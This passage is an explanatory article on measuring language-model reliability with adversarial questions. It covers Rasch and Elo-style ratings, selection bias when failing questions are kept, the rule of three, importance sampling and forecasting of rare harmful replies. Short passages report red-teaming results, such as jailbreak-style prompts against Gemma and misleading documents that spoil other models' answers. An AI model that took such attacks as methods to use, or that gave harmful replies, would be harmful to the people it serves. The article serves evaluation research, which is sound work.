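An answerer with s = 1 has a 27% chance of answering a question with d = 2 correctly, because 1/(1 + e) is about 0.27. On a question with d = 0, its chance is 73%. An answerer with s = 2 has a 50% chance when d = 2. If the weaker answerer were given only the easy questions and the stronger one only the hard ones, their raw scores would be 73% and 50%, which would rank them in the wrong order. Fitting the model means searching for the skills and difficulties that make the observed results most probable, and this ranks the two correctly if enough other results link them.

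If everyone answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks answerers in the same order as their raw scores. Its correction for question difficulty is therefore small in MathDuels, where each model attempts every problem except the thirty it wrote. The correction matters more in a contest where questioners tailor their questions to each opponent.

The formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests between two players. Here, one of the players is the question. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, with one unit of skill equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

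| Skill minus difficulty | Elo points | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −347 | 12% |
| −1 | −174 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |

Henniger and Poesia apply the formula to whole duels in The Token Games and count a draw as half a win for each side. GPT-5.4 is rated 1746, 301 points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 85% for GPT-5.4 in duels between them. The two models solved puzzles almost equally well, so the gap comes mostly from their puzzle writing.

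Questions also need a rule for crediting their authors. Xu and colleagues rate each author by the average difficulty of its problems. Marro and colleagues instead divide a question's difficulty into an author part α and a question part δ:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − α − δ))).

If an author's questions have a typical difficulty of 1 and one of them is 0.5 harder than usual, an answerer with skill 2 has a 62% chance of answering it correctly. Only seven models answer each question, too few to measure its difficulty well, so the method assumes that δ is probably small. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky results from moving the estimate far from the author's usual level.

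To test the ratings, Marro and colleagues fitted them on four fifths of the questions and predicted the results on the rest. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common result. The test was fairly easy, since the contestants included both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, but it shows that the ratings carry over to new questions.

### What the ratings leave undetermined

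Adding the same number to every skill and difficulty rating doesn't change the predictions, so only differences between ratings are meaningful. To fix the scale, Marro and colleagues set the average skill to zero, Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1000, and Xu and colleagues set Grok 4.1 Fast to 1500. GPT-5.4 is rated 1746 in The Token Games and 2268 as a solver in MathDuels, but this doesn't show that it did better in MathDuels.

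The results also can't determine the difficulty of a question that everyone answers correctly, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated difficulty falls. Xu and colleagues add a small penalty for extreme difficulties to stop this. For the 39% of their problems that every solver got right, the estimated difficulty therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty. This affects the author ratings more than the solver ratings, because each author's rating is an average over all of that author's problems.

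The overall MathDuels rating weights solving and writing equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 1919 to GPT-5.4's 1870, but GPT-5.4 is the better solver and would rank first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. Even with equal weights, the order is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (1856 to 2000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1798 to 1975 for GPT-5.4).

In Marro and colleagues' protocol, the questioner also criticizes the replies, so a low win rate can result from easy questions or weak criticism. Suppose 40% of the replies to one model's questions are wrong and it catches half of the errors, while 20% of the replies to another model's questions are wrong and it catches them all. Both models win 20% of their contests, and running more contests of this kind would not distinguish them. Having several critics examine the same answer would help, because an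 error that one finds and another misses shows a difference between the critics.

A false reference answer can also look like difficulty, so MathDuels limits an author's credit for a problem it got wrong to

min(d, m),

where d is the problem's difficulty and m is the average difficulty of the problems that the author answered correctly. Suppose an author has 29 such problems with an average difficulty of 0.5, and a 30th, with difficulty 3, that it got wrong. Without the cap, its average would rise to 0.58. With the cap, the 30th problem counts as 0.5 and the average stays the same. The author gains nothing from the mistake, but it doesn't lose anything either.

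### Comparing models with people

A high difficulty rating doesn't show whether a question exposes a weakness peculiar to models or is hard for everyone. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) objects to the common description of an adversarial question as one that people can answer and computers can't, because both people and computers vary widely in skill. AdvScore, a measure by Sung, Gor and colleagues in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), therefore compares, roughly speaking, the better half of people with the better half of computers.

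It starts from a version of the Rasch model that multiplies s − d by a number γ, called the question's discriminability. When γ is large, a small advantage in skill makes a right answer much more likely. When γ is near zero, skill makes hardly any difference, as might happen with "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has one answer for the country and another for the US state. The score for a question is

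μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the skilled people's chance of answering correctly minus the skilled models' chance. The discount δ (unrelated to the δ above) measures how much the chances of expert humans differ from one another, and κ is a bonus for discriminability. The integral in κ's definition equals γ, so κ = 1 − exp(−γ). If people have an 80% chance and models 50%, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the score is 0.3/1.1 × 1.63 = 0.45. A negative score means models do better than people.

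Sung and colleagues intended the discount to penalize ambiguous questions, but the formula does nearly the opposite. If skill makes no difference to a question, all the experts have the same chance and δ is zero. The experts' chances differ most on questions that separate them sharply. The published averages follow this pattern:

| Question set | δ | κ | AdvScore | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
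| AdvQA | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| FM2 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

The mistake has little effect because the discount is small and an ambiguous question usually gets a low score anyway. If skill makes no difference, people and models have the same chance and μ is zero.

AdvQA's first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sung and colleagues created the set and used AdvScore to reward its writers. The sets' scores over time are more informative. The Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* had the highest score when Sung and colleagues used only the models of 2020, but that score fell sharply as they added newer ones. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so even AdvQA may no longer favour people.

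## What the error rates say about reliability

A rating shows which models do better in a tournament, but anyone who plans to depend on a model also needs to know how often it will be wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses a definition of reliability from software engineering, the probability that a system will work without failing in future use under stated conditions. Those conditions include the questions people ask, so a model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. An adversarial questioner's questions may not resemble those of either user.

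### What a wrong answer can prove

If a questioner finds that a model gives the wrong date for a battle, the error could help support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can fail | One valid question that it answers wrongly |
| It often fails in ordinary use | Its error rate on a random sample of the questions users ask |
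| It has a systematic weakness | A high error rate on many new questions of one kind, well above its rate on other questions |

A model may have a systematic weakness that causes no trouble, such as failing every question about a subject that users never raise. It may also make frequent but unsystematic mistakes in ordinary use.

Many wrong answers don't establish a pattern if they come from only a few questions. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) analyses 2,316 answers from twelve models, but the questions are all versions of eight problems, with different numbers and in eleven languages. The most frequent type of failure was the same in every model, but the study attributes this mostly to the program that sorted the failures into types.

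Error rates on multiple-choice questions should also be compared with chance. Guessing among four options gives a wrong answer 75% of the time, so an error rate near 75% suggests that a model can't use the question at all. Lundy and colleagues point out that a model that does consistently worse than chance may be following a pattern. A misconception that always leads to the same wrong option would have this effect.

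### A worked example of selection

A questioner that tries many questions and keeps the ones the model gets wrong will overestimate how often those questions produce errors. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of error on each of 950 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50. The questioner asks every question once, then repeats the ones the model got wrong.

| Questions | Number | Chance of error | Expected failures | Expected failures when asked again |
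|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 950 | 2% | 19 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 50 | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.9% on average | 49 | 18.4 |

The model got all 49 questions wrong when the questioner selected them, but the same model gets only about 37.5% of them wrong when asked again. Many of the 49 were easy questions that the model happened to get wrong, and others were hard questions that it sometimes gets right.

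If question i makes up a share wᵢ of what users ask and has error rate eᵢ, the two quantities worth estimating are

- average error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ
- worst-case error = maxᵢ eᵢ.

In the example, the average error rate is 4.9% with equal shares, and the worst-case error rate is 60%. The 100% error rate on the selected questions is neither of these. The average depends on how often a user asks the hard questions. It is 2.6% if they make up 1% of the user's questions and 13.6% if they make up 20%.

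Asking again helps to identify the hard questions. Of the 18.4 questions that the model gets wrong twice, about 98% are hard and 59% are answered wrong a third time. But by then the procedure has dropped 32 of the 50 hard questions, because the model got each of them right at least once. A questioner who wants to find most of the hard questions should ask every question several times before dropping any.

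Some systems always give the same reply to the same question, so repeating it adds no information. For these systems, and for any claim about a systematic weakness, the questioner needs new questions of the same kind, with different names, numbers or wording. LivingArena's test of whether weaknesses persist used new questions in the same subject.

New questions don't remove every effect of selection. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the researchers kept a family of engineering problems only if at least two of three trial problems produced errors, then drew new problems from the families they had kept. A family with a true error rate of 30% would have up to a 22% chance of passing that screen. The new problems would measure that family's error rate correctly, but the average over the families that passed would still exceed the average over all families.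 The study therefore limits its results to the five families it used.

### When a search finds nothing

If a model answers n randomly chosen questions without an error, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With a true error rate of p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 right answers in a row, the rate is probably below 1%, since a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run only 4.9% of the time.

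The rule limits the average error but gives little information about the worst case. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up one in a thousand of the questions users ask. A random sample of 300 questions would include none of that kind 74% of the time.

The rule also fails when an adversary picks the questions. Suppose a model never errs in arithmetic but gets 20% of history questions wrong, and users ask about the two subjects equally often. A questioner who tries 300 arithmetic questions will find no errors, and the error rate would be below 1% under the rule, though it is actually 10%. An unsuccessful search is better evidence of reliability if the same questioner, with the same number of attempts, has found the weaknesses of similar models.

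*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for searches in general. A search can miss a failure because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst cases. It can also find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice.

### Estimating rare failures

An upper limit of 1% on the error rate is little use for a system that answers a million questions a day, because it still allows 10,000 errors daily. A tester using the rule of three would need 30,000 correct answers in a row to lower the limit to 0.01%. Researchers have several methods that require fewer answers.

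A tester can ask hard questions more often than users do and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. In the example, the tester might draw 500 questions from the hard group and 500 from the easy group, with repeats. The model would make about 300 errors on the hard questions and 10 on the easy ones, a raw error rate of 31%. The hard group supplies half the test but 5% of the original questions, so each hard error counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each easy error as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The corrected rate is (300 × 0.1 + 10 × 1.9)/1,000 = 4.9%, the true average.

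*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a program that learns where a model tends to fail and concentrates its questions there. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, the standard error is about 1% of the estimate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. An adversarial search can therefore give an accurate average error rate if the tester knows how often each question occurs in ordinary use and how strongly the search favoured it. A person who rewords a question until the model fails can't supply either of those numbers.

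*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the technique to the different replies a model can give to a single request. The researchers sample from a version of the model altered to make harmful replies more likely, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. A tester who drew 500 samples from the original model would most likely see no harmful replies.

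Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each query they estimate p, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and they look at how the highest values of p rise as the number of queries grows. For these highest values, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the highest p is typically 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 3/4. It should then be 2.25 among 10,000 queries and about 1.69 among 100,000, so the worst of those 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

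The method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous information. When it forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the reported figure was 72%, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. The method did better on multiple-choice questions about the model's own conduct, where its forecasts of p were off by 0.05 on average.

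The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest values in the small test. They also assume that later queries come from the same source and that people don't adapt to the model's replies, so they don't cover an adversarial questioner who adapts. Jones and colleagues also found that a failure can be likely across many queries even when no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

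*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a program that searches for extreme replies in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, varies them without letting the replies become less extreme, and repeats. If three stages each keep the top tenth and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. RareTrap needed as few as 200 replies, but it measured excessive length and repetition instead of wrong answers. It assembles its prompts from word fragments with the help of another language model, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

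The most direct way to estimate error rates in ordinary use is to start from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model and counts the undesired replies. In a study of GPT-5.4, for types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predicting the direction of a large change is much easier than predicting the rate, and Eshra and colleagues note that the method is less precise for very rare behaviours.

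### Questions filtered against one model

Keeping only the questions that one model fails can also make that model look much worse than an equally accurate one. Suppose a second model has the same average error of 4.9% as the model in the example and also has 50 hard questions, half of which are hard for both models. On the 49 questions that the first model failed, the second would fail about 20% of the time, while the first would fail 37.5% of the time if asked again.

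In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to filter four existing test sets. For each filter, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the remaining questions.

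Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was tested on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose. The tested versions had been trained separately from the ones used for filtering, so the disadvantage extended to other versions of the same base model. Questions that people had written to fool a model had the same effect. On two rounds of a logical inference test written to fool RoBERTa, a separately trained version of RoBERTa did markedly worse than chance.

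The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On one test set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%. When scores are that close to guessing, a few questions can easily change the ranking. Stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators disagreed, much as the human-written sets ended up with faulty questions.

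Evidence from newer models is thinner. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) filtered TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a separate program that represents text as numbers. The rankings after filtering correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the originals, so filtering may do little harm to a ranking when none of the ranked models does the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for the opposite bias, in which models from the families used for filtering score too high. With the Claude and GPT families left out, the remaining models from the filtering families averaged 5.96, and three outside models averaged 6.17. With so few outside models, differences in ability could easily explain the gap.

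Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that was used to filter its questions. The same caution applies to the models that screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam.

### Whether other models fail too

If a failure comes from one model's quirks, other models should mostly get the question right. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), prompts developed to draw harmful replies from one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on that generation, but only 1.4% to 7.9% on others. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), by contrast, misleading documents written to spoil the answers of the older Llama-2-7B also worked 67% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

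The cause of the failure may explain the difference. A misleading document gives any reader bad information, whereas odd phrasing affects only models that are sensitive to it. *AdversaBench* (2026) fits this explanation. It took 15 prompts that had defeated a small Llama model and tried them on one about eight times larger. Prompts with ambiguous or conflicting instructions carried over best. But a request with no clear right answer should defeat any model, so these failures are also the weakest evidence about a model's ability.

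When every model fails a question, the question may be faulty. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of searching the web, all five models failed the same 244 of 423 questions, and only one model answered each of another 49 correctly. The models may share weaknesses, but counting failures can't distinguish those from faulty questions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), there were only six questions, out of 1,360 about cause and effect, that all six models failed. Four were about history, including one on the German hyperinflation of the 1920s. The models accurately explained how the government had printed money to cover its deficits, but lost the point because they missed other causes in the reference answer. The study describes their reasoning as incomplete rather than wrong.

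Failures carry over less well to newer models, which soon answered most of the questions written against BiDAF and most of the Leipzig problems. An adversarial error rate therefore goes out of date quickly, even if it was accurate when measured.

### Whether retraining removes the weakness

Developers can train a model on the failures that a questioner finds, but a simple before-and-after comparison will exaggerate the benefit. In the example, the model failed all 49 selected questions at first and would fail only about 18 on a second attempt without any retraining. A developer who retrained it before the second attempt might credit the training with fixing 31 of them, even if it had done nothing. A fair test compares the retrained model's results with the old model's results on a second attempt.

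Another risk is that the model learns the known questions and little else. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either in the ordinary way or against a live model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

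Training on adversarial questions helped mainly with other adversarial questions. On questions that the model BERT had answered wrongly, RoBERTa got 49.2% exactly right after training on questions of that type and 42.9% after training on ordinary ones. But BERT scored significantly higher on nine of twelve unrelated question sets when trained on ordinary questions, and more than ten points higher on six. On a biomedical set, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions it had answered wrongly.

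A random selection from all the adversarial group's questions usually worked better than only the ones that had fooled the model. On the biomedical set, the random selection brought BERT to 30.3%. Part of the damage therefore seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, which narrows the range of questions and probably raises the share with wrong reference answers.

Results were better after many rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts separately wrote roughly 1,000 test statements without trying to fool any model.

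Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on statements written against the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors on the experts' test than the one trained on ordinary statements. The unchanging opponent also produced better training material than no opponent, but the gain was smaller. This is good evidence that retraining can remove weaknesses, not just correct errors on known examples. However, all the statements, including the experts', were about the same ten paragraphs, and twenty rounds can cover a much larger share of the possible questions about ten paragraphs than about all of Wikipedia.

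For current models, the evidence is less direct. R-Zero trained a model on questions near the limit of its ability, and the model's scores rose on seven separate mathematics tests, which it could not have achieved by memorising the training questions. But the training was meant to improve the model generally, not to repair a particular weakness. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examines 74 versions of the older Llama 2 model that researchers had trained on a single benchmark, most of them on the test questions themselves. According to its title, such training inflates scores, so better results on published failures prove little. A developer would need new questions of the same kind to show that a weakness is gone, and an ordinary test to check that nothing else got worse.

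### Hidden weaknesses and odd questions

Supporters of adversarial tests argue that the tests reveal weaknesses that averages hide. In the example, 5% of the questions cause 61% of the errors, which the average error rate of 4.9% does not show. Real models have hidden weaknesses too. Akimitsu found that almost every model tested had trouble with irrelevant passages.

Critics reply that these tests measure the questioner's taste in odd questions. The experiment by Kaushik and colleagues partly supports them. Of 1,130 questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 that fooled BERT. Some workers ignored their instructions and asked about the passage itself, for example by asking which number was one less than the largest number in it. Since the researchers assigned workers at random, the shift in questions must be due to the model and the bonus.

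But the questioners' tastes don't fully explain the shift. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid dates because BERT was good at them. If so, the odd mix of questions reflects what the model could and couldn't do. Taste alone also wouldn't explain why, in LivingArena, a second questioner tended to find errors in the same subjects as the first, although models that are weak at everything could account for some of that pattern.

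The headline error rate is open to criticism because it depends on how long the questioner searched, which questions it discarded and which model it searched against. Even an accurate error rate for one kind of question doesn't show how much the weakness matters, because that also depends on how often users ask such questions. If a model fails 60% of the time on a kind of question that makes up one in 100,000 user questions, it will make six such errors per million answers. If that kind makes up one in 100, it will make 6,000. An adversarial test followed by new questions of the same kind can establish the failure rate, but only records of what users ask can show how common those questions are.
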